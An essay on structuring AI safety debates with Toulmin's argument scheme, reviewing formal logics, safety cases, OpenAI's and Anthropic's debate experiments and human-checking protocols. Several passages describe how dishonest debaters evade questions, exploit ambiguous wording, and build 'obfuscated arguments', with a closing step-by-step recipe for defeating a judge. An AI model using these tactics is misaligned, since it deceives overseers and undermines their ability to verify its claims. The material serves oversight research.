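Toulmin compared three warrants: a whale will be a mammal, a Bermudan will be a Briton, and a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. Each permits the same kind of step, from what someone or something is to a further fact about it. But the warrant about whales rests on a system of zoological classification, the one about Bermudans on nationality statutes, and the one about Saudi Arabians on statistics about religion. A new survey could therefore overturn the warrant about Saudi Arabians but not the one about Bermudans.

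A judge therefore needs to know what kind of backing a warrant requires. A debater may sound convincing without supporting the warrant, for example by answering a question about the law with a moral principle, or a question about physics with a famous physicist's opinion.

Toulmin sometimes wrote as though every warrant belonged to a field with its own standards. Hitchcock drops this claim in response to another critic, Ralph Johnson. He discusses a jealous husband who concludes that his wife is having an affair because he saw her walking to the bus stop with a man from her office. The husband's rule is false, but it belongs to no organised body of knowledge that could show this. A judge can test everyday rules like this only against common experience.

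### A formal version of the scheme

Toulmin left it unclear when one argument defeats another. Bex and Prakken, in *Toulmin Argumentation Logic*, supply a formal definition. They write a basic argument as a single sentence:

*Grounds, so (qualifier) claim, since warrant, on account of backing, except when rebuttal.*

The warrant must be a rule with the grounds as its conditions and the claim as its consequence. If the qualifier is "necessarily" or "certainly", the argument has no rebuttal, because the rule allows no exceptions.

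The ground or warrant of one argument can also be the claim of another. In one of Toulmin's examples, Petersen is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic, because he is a Swede and scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholic. Bex and Prakken add a second argument whose claim is the warrant about Swedes. Its ground is that fewer than 2% of the Swedes in a sample were Roman Catholic, and its rebuttal is that the sample was biased. The first argument's rebuttal is that Petersen was born in a Roman Catholic country.

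Bex and Prakken define an attack narrowly. Argument *A* attacks argument *B* if and only if the claim of *A* is the rebuttal of *B*, or of an argument that *B* contains. An opponent can attack the conclusion about Petersen by arguing that he was born in a Roman Catholic country, or that the sample was biased. The opponent needs an argument that this sample was biased, and can't just mention that a sample might be. Bex and Prakken work out which arguments are acceptable using P. M. Dung's theory of argumentation, in which an acceptable argument needs a defence against every attack on it.

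Toulmin was also ambiguous about what a successful rebuttal achieves. Bex and Prakken decide that it only removes the support for the claim. If the survey was biased, we no longer have a reason to think that Petersen isn't Catholic, but that doesn't give us a reason to think that he is.

In Bex and Prakken's logic, nobody can attack grounds or backing, because Toulmin didn't consider such attacks. This would be a serious gap in a debate where one side may lie about the facts. But they show how to translate their arguments into ASPIC+, an existing framework for formal argument that also allows attacks on premises and conclusions. They hope this will help researchers who already use Toulmin's parts with large language models.

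Qualified warrants also weaken the premise that a false answer rests on at least one false step. Petersen may be one of the few Swedes who are Catholic but were not born in a Catholic country. The claim would then be false even though the ground is true, the warrant is sound and the rebuttal does not apply. An honest opponent could not point to a faulty part and could only offer other evidence about Petersen.

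### From the scheme to a debater

*Using Reversed Toulmin Arguments* (Buehrer and Chong, 2018) proposes an AI personal adviser that predicts the likely effects of a person's actions and learns by comparing its predictions with what happens. An algorithm called "Debater" then arranges the adviser's models and experiences as Toulmin arguments to convince the person that its "worldview model is correct, at least for certain cases".

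In their version, the grounds are the conditions before an action and the claim is the conditions that result. The warrant is the action, represented as a link from one state of the world to another. The qualifier gives a probability or a degree of trust. They recognise six kinds of warrant, including analogy, cause and effect, and authority. A person could in principle ask an adviser about each link, which would make the adviser's reasoning easier to inspect than an ordinary neural network's.

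"Reversed" in Buehrer and Chong's title refers partly to working backwards from the desired result to the argument most likely to achieve it. They observe that an alcoholic is more likely to be moved by what happened to people he knows than by the probability of a car accident. The adviser would therefore choose the types of argument that had worked best on that person before. This would be useful if the adviser were right, but it would also make a mistaken adviser more persuasive. Buehrer and Chong describe no opposing debater, no judge and no test. The person can ignore the adviser or switch it off, but has no help in finding its mistakes.

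*Specification and Implementation of Toulmin Dialogue Game* (Bench-Capon, 1998) adds the missing exchange between two sides. The game has separate moves for requesting grounds, a warrant, backing and unstated assumptions. In one example, player A says John should not get sickness benefit because he is lazy. Player B accepts that John is lazy but asks why that matters. A states the rule that lazy people should not get the benefit. B asks whether there is such a law, and A has to withdraw the rule.

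A tries again, arguing that John is fit for work and that the Social Security Act denies the benefit to people who are. B accepts the rule and asks how A knows that John is fit. A has seen him gardening. B accepts this too, but cites a ruling that "fit for work" means fit for suitable work. Gardening is not suitable work for John, who is a university lecturer, so A gives up. At each turn the players know whether they are arguing about a fact, a rule or an exception. Bench-Capon's computer program records what each player has accepted and which claims are still open.

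The players in this game try to reach a claim that both accept, with a complete argument for it, rather than to win. A referee directs the turns but does not decide who is right. The game has no qualifier, because the players agree beforehand on the required strength of proof. When a player cites an authority for a rule, the opponent is committed to the rule and can't challenge the authority. That may be acceptable when the authority is an Act of Parliament, but it would let a dishonest debater invent an authority.

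### The rules of a Toulmin-structured debate

The rules below combine ideas from Toulmin's scheme, Bench-Capon's separate moves, Bex and Prakken's nested arguments and the 2018 debate game. None of these works sets out the rules in this form.

1. **Filing.** Each debater gives its answer and states its account in Toulmin's six parts. It can't change them afterwards.
2. **Attack.** The opponent names one part and explains what is wrong with it.
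3. **Reply.** The debater defends that part. If the opponent attacked a ground, the debater gives evidence for it. If the opponent attacked the warrant, the debater supplies or expands its backing. An opponent who relies on an exception must argue that it applies, and the debater answers that argument.
4. **Next claim.** The backing, or whatever else the debater has offered in defence, becomes the next claim, with grounds and a warrant of its own. The opponent can attack any part of this new argument.
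5. **Ruling.** When the debaters stop, the judge rules only on the part that is still in dispute. If an essential part fails, the account that depends on it fails too.

A debate under these rules might never end without a limit. Toulmin noticed that if one person challenges every warrant the other offers, each warrant will need another to defend it, and "argument could scarcely begin". The debate has to stop at a warrant that the judge accepts without further support, or after a fixed number of turns.

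Demands for backing may also fail to make a dispute easier to judge, whereas the dispute over the 1,024-step calculation was certain to narrow to a single step that the judge could check. The backing for a medical rule might be a clinical trial, and the backing for the trial's method might be a theorem in statistics. A judge who was unsure about the medical rule would probably be even less sure about the theorem.

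Fixed parts can also penalise an honest debater for careless wording. If it states its warrant too broadly, the opponent can find a counterexample even though the answer is true. Letting debaters narrow their warrants would solve this, but it would again let dishonest debaters retreat. A compromise would be to allow one correction, announced to the judge before the opponent's next attack.

### A melting ice cube

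Suppose an ice cube is floating in a glass of fresh water. When it melts, does the water level change? Alice, the honest debater, argues that it stays the same, while Bob, the dishonest debater, argues that it rises.

| Part | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The level will stay the same. | The level will rise. |
| Grounds | The ice is floating, and it will melt into water. | Part of the ice is above the surface, and it will melt into the glass. |
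| Warrant | A floating body displaces its own weight of water. If it turns into water, that water exactly fills the space it took up below the surface. | When something above the surface goes into the water, the level rises. |
| Backing | Archimedes' principle, and measurements of floating bodies | A pebble dropped into a glass of water raises the level. |
| Qualifier | Presumably | Almost certainly |
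| Rebuttal | The water is salty, or the ice contains a dense object. | Some of the water evaporates or spills. |

Bob's grounds are true. A 100-gram ice cube has a volume of about 109 cubic centimetres. To float in fresh water, it must displace 100 grams of water, which take up about 100 cubic centimetres. So about 100 cubic centimetres of the ice are below the surface and 9 are above it. The pebble also raises the level, so a judge who checked only Bob's facts would find nothing wrong with them.

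Alice therefore attacks the warrant. Bob replies with his backing, the pebble, which becomes the next claim. Alice accepts what he says about pebbles but denies that it applies to ice, so she is now attacking this second argument's warrant. When a pebble falls into the glass, it and everything already there keep their size, but ice shrinks as it melts. The 100 cubic centimetres of ice below the surface become about 92 of water, leaving a gap of 8. The 9 above the surface become about 8, which fill the gap.

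The judge now has to decide whether a rule about pebbles still holds if something already in the water shrinks at the same time. That doesn't require knowing Archimedes' principle. Bob could still deny that ice shrinks when it melts, but that would be a dispute about a fact, which the judge could settle by remembering what happens to a full bottle of water in a freezer.

Refuting Bob does not prove that Alice is right. He might have argued instead that the level falls, because ice takes up less room once it has melted. Again, his ground would be true but his warrant faulty, because it would ignore the water from the ice above the surface. Alice's objection to "rises" would not refute this argument. To accept her answer, the judge also needs to see her own account hold up against objections.

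Bob could attack it by claiming that an exception in her rebuttal applies. In seawater, which has a density of about 1.025 grams per cubic centimetre, the cube would displace only about 97.6 cubic centimetres but melt into about 100, so the level would rise. If the ice contained a 10-gram stone with a volume of 4 cubic centimetres, they would displace 110 cubic centimetres of fresh water while floating, but the meltwater and sunken stone would take up only 104, so the level would fall. But the question specifies fresh water and an ordinary ice cube, so Bob would have no grounds for claiming either exception.

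A judge who has adopted Alice's account can work out both of these variations, but one who remembers only "the level stays the same" will get them wrong.

The example is easy for the judge because Bob states his bad rule openly. He could have used a sound rule instead, that the level rises if melting adds to the total volume below the surface. But Bex and Prakken require the grounds to match the warrant's conditions, so his grounds would then have to include the false statement that melting does add to this volume. Bob can move the fault from one part of his argument to another, and Alice has to find it.

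### Argument networks

A debate usually follows one line of attack, so the judge never sees most of the case. Tor Økland Barstad's *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* proposes breaking the whole case into a network of small nodes. Each node contains either an assumption or a step from assumptions to a conclusion, and one node's conclusion can be an assumption in another. A reviewer who agrees with every node has agreed with the entire argument.

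People wouldn't have to read most of the nodes, because other AI systems would predict how various human reviewers would assess each one. A formula would combine the predictions into a score. It could also favour reviewers who are hard to fool, or reject any node that doesn't fit one of a few approved forms of argument. Long chains would be risky. If a conclusion needed 50 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 were right would be only about 61%.

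Barstad would test such a scoring formula by looking for what he calls wiggle room. AI systems try to build high-scoring networks for contradictory claims, such as that 97 is prime and that it is not, and earn a reward if they succeed. With the ice cube, high scores for both Alice's and Bob's networks would show that the reviewers or the formula could be fooled, but not which network was false. Nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand, but the AI systems must try their hardest to expose the weakness, and Barstad is describing hypothetical future systems with superhuman abilities. He also assumes that people can review each piece separately and that AI can predict their assessments accurately.

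### Modgil's dialogues between people and AI

Modgil, in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, wants people to argue with the AI themselves rather than watch a debate and judge it. He draws on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that people reason poorly alone because they look for support for what they already believe, but do better in discussion, where others challenge them. This advantage depends on the participants sharing an interest in the truth, and a debater rewarded for winning may not share that interest.

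Modgil wants such dialogues to settle ethical questions, including new ones that people are unsure about. The AI would contribute information and foresight, and people would contribute their values. He also suggests using such dialogues to train doctors. A program could question a medical student's diagnosis and propose alternatives, as a senior doctor does on a ward round.

A computer can keep score in these dialogues without understanding the subject. A statement is winning if every attack on it is losing, and an attack that nobody has answered is winning. Suppose Bob claims that the water level rises, Alice asks why, Bob cites the pebble, and Alice replies that ice shrinks. If the exchange stops there, Alice's last reply is winning, so the pebble argument is losing, her question is winning, and Bob's claim is losing. If Bob then added any attack that the rules allowed, even a bad one,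 the result would reverse until Alice answered it, whereas a human judge could dismiss a bad attack at once. The score reliably reflects the arguments that can be built from what the participants have said only if they make every one that the rules allow.

Modgil also describes a program that helped doctors discuss which patients should receive donated organs. It used standard lists of questions for challenging an argument, such as whether an action would have undesirable side effects. These questions were too general to guide the doctors, so the developers had to write versions specific to medical safety. A Toulmin-structured debate might also need field-specific questions to guide debaters and judges, since an instruction to "attack the warrant" doesn't specify what counts as good backing in a particular field.

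### Claims, arguments and evidence in safety engineering

Engineers already use a scheme much like Toulmin's to argue that nuclear plants, aircraft systems and railways are safe. They write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. One common notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that someone can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". The evidence is roughly what Toulmin calls grounds, and the argument that links it to the claim is roughly his warrant.

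Accounts differ on whether CAE derives from Toulmin's work. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes existing safety-case notations as building on his foundations. But Bloomfield and Bishop, who worked on the method at Adelard, trace it in *Safety and Assurance Cases* (2010) to their involvement in the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They call their work similar to Toulmin's but "developed somewhat independently". Their first-hand account suggests that CAE resembles his scheme more than it derives from it. If so, engineers arrived at much the same division of an argument while working on a practical problem, which counts in favour of the division.

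An independent assessor reviews a safety case, so that more than one person or team examines the evidence, but there is no opponent who wins by defeating it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* warns that engineers sometimes write safety cases after the design is finished, and then tend to look for evidence that confirms what they have already decided. To fix this, it recommends applying the existing notations better rather than inventing new ones. Safety cases for AI now exist too, including the sketch for debate by Buhl and colleagues. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) covers AI safety cases alongside CAE.

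Bloomfield and Bishop found that engineers' safety cases seldom made the step from evidence to claim explicit. NASA's *Claim-Argument-Evidence Notation Arguments* treats this step, the argument element, as optional, though including it is often good practice. If Bob could also leave out his warrant, he would submit a true statement about ice above the surface and a false claim about the water level, and Alice would have to guess the rule connecting them before she could attack it.

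## Whether structure helps a judge check an argument

A debater that has to state its rule openly can still state it vaguely, or ignore questions about it. To study how debaters get away with this, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI ran debates in the second half of 2019 in which people played every role. *Writeup* describes these debates, which used questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of physical concepts but little calculation. One of the puzzles is the water-level problem mentioned earlier, in which a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts.

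The team wanted questions whose answers debaters could both find and explain. A question about slinkies was a problem because videos established what happens, but nobody could find a compelling explanation of why.

### How dishonest debaters escaped

At first the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to use paid online workers as judges, but the workers rushed through the transcripts. Even very capable and motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

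In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater understood the question but, to avoid answering it, asked what "density varying" meant and added a question of their own. After a few exchanges like this, judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Many debates turned into two people repeating their most convincing point in slightly different words.

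Dishonest debaters also gained control of how the judge approached the problem by breaking it down in the wrong way. They then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking this case than when they could present their own. The team therefore wanted both debaters to present an argument and attack the other's, with both writing at the same time.

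### Narrowing the debate to one claim

The team tried formal styles of argument and commitments made in advance, and settled on a format that narrows the dispute each round. Each debater makes an argument of two to four claims, totaling at most 250 characters. Each then objects to the other's claims or to the way they fit together. A debater can challenge an objection or concede it, in which case the objection becomes part of that debater's argument. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

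The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest. One proven lie therefore settles the debate, and the judge can accept anything both debaters agree on. The team thought that catching a lie would be much easier than weighing two long arguments.

But a small piece of an argument is often ambiguous without the rest. In another debate, a dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water once the air has gone, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. It could also mean the ice and the air together. The tub would overflow if they displaced more water together, but they don't. The debater used the first meaning when the opponent questioned the displacement, and the second when the opponent questioned the overflow.

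The judge can't simply penalise ambiguity, because 250 characters are too few for an honest debater to be precise either. Explaining the trick also uses up space, and judges found the explanation hard to follow.

### What cross-examination fixed

Cross-examination lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, taken just after the opponent wrote the disputed words. The copy has no information about which part of the argument will later be attacked, so it can't adapt its answer to the attack. Each question and each answer is limited to 200 characters. The questioner can ask several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. The judge reads only that exchange, so the others take up none of the judge's time.

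In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copies usually answer that it means only the ice, the debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If they usually include the air, the debater points out that the air escapes rather than sinking. If they refuse to choose, the debater can rephrase the question and, if that fails, show the judge that they are evading it.

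The team's practice example used prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10: three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two are 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only one is 7. Once a copy of the dishonest debater has stated which meaning it intends, the honest debater knows whether to challenge the addition or the count of primes between 5 and 10.

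Cross-examination also strengthens debate in theory. In the 1,024-step calculation, Alice could state each midpoint value in full. If the values were too long for the judge to read, she could only describe them loosely, and could change what she meant whenever Bob chose a half to dispute. With cross-examination, Bob can ask early copies of Alice for a single digit of a value. If the copies agree on every digit, she has in effect committed to the whole value, and if they disagree, Bob can show the contradiction. For debaters with unlimited computing power, this extends the questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that may take exponentially long to check.

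Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team used substitutes for copies. In one version, if an answer surprises the opponent, the debaters go back to the earlier round, fix the answer, and replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. In an untested version, each debater has a partner who leaves the room, later sees the debate only up to the words being questioned, and answers the same question. If the other side's partner can tell the two answers apart, the debater who changed their story loses. A commenter pointed out that a guess between two answers is right half the time, so a losing side would gain by making accusations at random.

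The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They reported no measured accuracy for any format, only that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples. The trials are therefore weak evidence that the new rules fix the problems of free debate, though they are good evidence of what those problems are. The team also worried that copies of a debater would have to be unpredictable to their opponent while agreeing with one another, which could make training unstable. The rules did not help when a flawed argument was too long for either debater to find the flaw.

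### The case against imposed structure

Anthropic, another AI company, took the opposite view in a research agenda on debate that it was developing with New York University in 2023. The agenda imposes no structure on the debates. The debaters learn what convinces the judge, and the judge learns which habits of argument lead to correct verdicts by training on many debates about questions whose answers the experimenters know. The judge evaluates the whole argument in one continuous transcript, rather than a single disputed claim. The debate can end without a decision if neither side makes a complete and convincing case.

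Anthropic expected its format, in which the judge has to assess everything, to be less brittle than OpenAI's. Under OpenAI's format, a judge who misunderstands the final claim gets the whole question wrong, however clear the rest of the debate was. But having to assess everything makes some questions extremely laborious to resolve and others perhaps impossible. Anthropic's approach also depends on how well a judge's habits carry over from questions with known answers to questions without them, since a dishonest debater might find a trick that never came up in training.

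In Anthropic's experiment from that year, versions of the AI model Claude 2 wrote one argument for each of two answers to a question about a passage. The judge, another AI model, could not see the passage, and neither debater saw the other's argument. As training progressed, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a model that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. A program marked which quotations really came from the passage, and the judge was instructed to trust only those. The experiment did not compare the two approaches, but the marked quotations gave the judge one fixed aid for checking the arguments.

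Some evidence from human judges counts against judging steps in isolation. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites 2020 experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their assessments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A format that rests the whole debate on one step therefore needs a step that different people would judge the same way.

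### Extracting the structure from ordinary text

Debaters could also write freely if software extracted the parts of their arguments afterwards. The hardest part to extract is usually the warrant, which people tend to leave unsaid. Gupta, Zuckerman and O'Connor found in *Harnessing Toulmin's theory for zero-shot argument explication* (2024) that adding "According to Toulmin model" after an argument was enough to make a language model break it into its parts. In a second stage, they paired the claim with each reason and asked for the warrant connecting the two.

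The researchers tested this on 445 short arguments from news comments and 112 paragraph-length arguments. GPT-4 named a claim, grounds and a warrant in 99% of its responses to the short arguments and all of its responses to the longer ones. Falcon-40B, the weakest of the four models, did so in 35% and 42.5%, respectively. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain the longer arguments but didn't mention Toulmin in the prompt, at most 38% of its responses discussed these parts at all.

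A response can name all three parts and still fill them in badly. One test argument combines the claim that the state needs the death penalty as a deterrent with a complaint that some criminals enjoy comfortable prisons. In the first stage, GPT-4 gave the warrant as the assumption that the death penalty will deter criminals. This nearly repeats the claim and doesn't explain how comfortable prisons are relevant. Gupta and colleagues also accept "if the reason is true, then the claim is true" as a warrant when a reason is sufficient by itself, but this gives an opponent no general rule to test. Gupta and colleagues had people assess whether the breakdowns were valid, which doesn't measure whether reading a breakdown makes a judge better at spotting a false argument.

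Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, turn longer texts into graphs. One AI model picks out the individual statements. A second takes them in pairs and classifies one as supporting the other, attacking it or having no bearing on it. The user can add a list of known facts, and the program reports every statement that a fact attacks.

On a standard collection of student essays, their best model had an F1 score of 94.4 out of 100 for labelling the words that belong to a statement, and 87.0 when the whole statement had to match exactly. F1 combines the share of a system's findings that are correct with the share of the correct items that it finds. For relations between statements, the best model scored 0.81 out of 1, and the much smaller model they used in practice scored about 0.79.

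The smaller model found 83% of supporting links and 70% of attacks, even though people had already divided the test texts into statements. If its misses were independent, it would find every link in a chain of five supporting steps only about 39% of the time. A judge who relied on the graph would also miss 30% of the attacks. Cakar and Kristensson planted facts that contradicted statements in a risk assessment, and the program found contradictions, but they didn't report how often it did so and tested no human judges. This check would miss a false statement that contradicts nothing on the list.

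### Where experts' reasoning does not fit the map

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a workspace in which a person and a language model edit the same Toulmin diagram. The model extracts claims, grounds, warrants and the other parts from a set of documents, and can propose additions, which only the person can accept. The person can also mark a part as doubtful, or set a source aside to see how much of the argument still holds without it.

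In one worked example, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when added to an existing treatment. The program finds 16 pieces of evidence in favour and 4 against, but 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice. The argument needs a warrant that results in mice carry over to people, and none of the documents states one. In the human trial, tumours responded in 27.7% of patients who received the combination and 36.0% of those who received the existing treatment alone. The researcher ends up with a narrower claim about mice, whereas someone who only counted the evidence for and against would have wrongly concluded that the drug helps patients.

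Vink and colleagues then showed the program to a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist, in sessions of about an hour each. All four recognised the kinds of reasoning it represents, and the immunologist thought that arguments in scientific papers basically follow Toulmin's scheme. But the diagram can give a strong source and a weak one the same role. The lawyer pointed out that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs rulings from lower courts, and that lawyers always ask how recent and credible a source is. The immunologist likewise gave less weight to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed.

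The analyst had a different objection, which was that they came to understand documents by sorting through them by hand, and a ready-made diagram would take over some of that work. The lawyer said attorneys work in different ways and value the freedom to try things out. The lawyer usually starts an argument from a claim, while the analyst first collects pieces of information until a picture emerges.

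Vink and colleagues respond that the diagram need not be the only record of someone's reasoning. A program could keep a formal structure in the background while people work with notes and sketches, and could show a source's date and authority separately from its part in the argument. That would address the lawyer's complaint about weight better than the analyst's complaint about understanding. A debate judge, who is supposed to know less than the debaters, may also be unable to supply the missing judgement about which sources matter. The study can't settle this, because it didn't compare the workspace with any other way of working or measure whether people reached more accurate conclusions.

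### Critical questions as a test

A judge could also test an argument by asking questions suited to its type. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued common types of argument, with critical questions for each. If an argument appeals to consequences, for example, the judge can ask how likely those consequences are. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) used this catalogue to examine how nine AI models defend their answers to 200 moral dilemmas.

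Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the pattern in each argument and adapted the critical questions to the dilemma. The model under test answered the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then scored its defence on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. They agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and people decided the other 352.

About 18% of the scored defences failed on at least one point. GPT-5.4 failed in 1.0% of its cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54.8%. Low-scoring defences were about as long as high-scoring ones, but used more words such as "might" and "could". Only 2.1% of all defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Most weak defences qualified a claim after a question exposed a difficulty.

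Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish a justified qualification from an evasion. This would be a serious problem in a debate, because an honest debater that narrows a claim in response to a good objection could score lower than a dishonest one that never concedes anything. Under the 2018 rules, by contrast, the judge should reward a debater that admits ignorance and can defend the admission.

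Henselmans and colleagues also deliberately chose dilemmas with no agreed answers, because they wanted a test that doesn't need them. Their results therefore can't show whether well-defended answers are true more often than badly defended ones. On at least one dilemma in five, each model they could compare justified its answer with a different type of argument than it had used in its earlier reasoning. A judge who questions only the justification may be testing an argument that the model did not use to reach its answer.

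### Accepting a claim only after passed checks

In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, a person questions one AI system about a claim, without an opposing debater. The person may ask anything, but a check counts towards accepting the claim only if it has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI replies. The person rejects the claim if a check fails and accepts it if enough checks pass, regardless of how convincing the AI sounds.

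Suppose an AI has drawn up a conference timetable and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, for example that Lee's two sessions must not overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If Lee's keynote ends at 10:30 but Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the check fails, whatever explanation the AI gives. If the timetable breaks at least one of the *J* requirements, each check has at least a 1/*J* chance of finding a conflict.

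Some checks are much stronger. For example, Freivalds' check tests whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. It multiplies the tables by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong answer has at most a 1/2 chance of passing one check, and at most a 1/32 chance, or about 3.1%, of passing five independent checks.

People make mistakes, however. Let *q* be the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and *c* the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. The person then catches a false claim with a probability of at least *c*(1 − *q*), so the claim passes with a probability of at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). This bound assumes the worst case, in which every botched check lets the claim through. With *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.9, a false claim has at most a 0.55 probability of passing one check, and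 at most 0.55⁵, or about 5.0%, of passing five independent checks.

Mistakes harm true claims more, because one failed check is enough to reject a claim. If the AI always answers adequately, a true claim passes *n* checks with probability at least *cⁿ*. The table gives both limits for five checks with *q* = 0.5.

| Chance of performing each check correctly | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
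|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1% | 100% |
| 99% | 3.3% | 95.1% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 59.0% |
| 80% | 7.8% | 32.8% |

With ten checks at 90% reliability, a false claim's maximum chance of passing falls to about 0.25%, but a true claim's minimum chance of passing falls to 35%. If the AI sometimes fails to supply the right records, that minimum is even lower.

Zhang and colleagues compare five Freivalds checks with multiplying the tables out once in full. They want a method that accepts at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Under their assumptions about human effort and error, the five checks meet both targets, accepting at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91.1% of true ones. The full calculation accepts up to 6.2% of false claims, missing the first target, but it would meet both if it were half as mentally demanding as they assume. Whether small checks are better depends on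 how often people make mistakes, which nobody has measured for these tasks.

Random checks work badly when a fault is rare. For a timetable with 100 requirements and an organiser who judges each check correctly 90% of the time, Zhang and colleagues calculate that more than 300 passed checks are needed to reduce the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss a conflict at most 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes were independent. The organiser can use some rounds to follow up suspicions, but this weakens the evidence from each passed round unless those questions have a guaranteed chance of finding a conflict.

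An opponent who can find the fault saves the judge most of this checking. If one step in a 1,024-step calculation is wrong, a judge who checks steps at random needs more than 3,000 perfect checks to cut the chance of missing it to 5%. An honest opponent can point to the step, and the judge checks it once. Random checking works without anyone knowing where the fault is, but someone must be able to list everything that could be wrong, which is possible for a timetable but hardly possible for a claim about whether a policy is wise.

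Zhang and colleagues tested the question-and-answer format only with AI models in both roles, and left out the prescribed checks and the rule for accepting a claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 difficult science questions. Of the answers Haiku accepted unchanged, 93.5% were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers, Haiku accepted 6.1% of them, or 9.1% when they also told it that it faced a smaller model. On 513 harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted unchanged 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and only 25.0% of the right ones.

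Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment in which three groups of people get the same total time to check a claim. One group would check the claim all at once, another would check small pieces of evidence laid out in advance, and the third would ask the AI for each piece. Comparing the first two groups would show whether dividing up an argument helps a person judge it, and comparing the last two would show whether being able to ask questions also helps.

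## False arguments whose flaw no one can locate

An honest debater can point the judge to a faulty step only if it knows where the fault is, and a dishonest debater can often prevent that. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported this in 2020 after further debates about physics problems. They called the tactic an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, and three other conditions hold:

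- A small number of faulty steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that nobody is likely to find a fault by working through it in any simple way.
- Neither debater knows where the faults are, so the honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

For each false argument of this kind, there can be a true one that looks the same to the judge. It is just as long, a few mistakes would ruin it too, and a dishonest opponent says it contains a flaw but can't say where. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the true argument and almost always correct in the false one.

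### The ball and the pole

One of the physics problems concerned a ball attached to a pole by a string, and the dishonest answer was "It speeds up". Suppose the ball slides on a table and the free part of the string gets shorter as it winds round the pole. Ignoring friction, the ball keeps the same speed, because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion.

Bob can locate the flaw in some of the false arguments that Alice, the dishonest debater, could make. She could commit an ordinary fallacy by arguing that the ball speeds up just as a spinning skater does when she pulls in her arms. Bob can reply that the skater pulls towards the axis she is spinning around, while the string pulls towards the edge of the pole. Alice could also lie about the ball's speed after one turn, but Bob could calculate the speed and expose her.

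In an obfuscated argument, the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano drew their examples as trees, with the dishonest answer at the top and two sub-questions below it, each with sub-questions of its own, and so on. In one example, answering "yes" to the top two sub-questions is supposed to imply that a ball speeds up. The tree contains a flaw if an answer doesn't follow from the ones below it, or if an answer at the bottom is obviously worse than the honest alternative. Near the top, nothing indicates which half contains the flaw, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without reading every part. One reader noticed that the honest debater had doubted each part equally, as anyone would who knew only that the conclusion was false.

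Cross-examination doesn't help Bob here. Alice doesn't know where the fault is either, so copies of her can answer every question consistently.

### Building an argument around an unknown fault

Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such an argument:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
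3. Make sure the sub-claim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would help your case if the judge accepted it although it was false.
4. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Defend both of these claims in the same way.

After many repetitions, Alice is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

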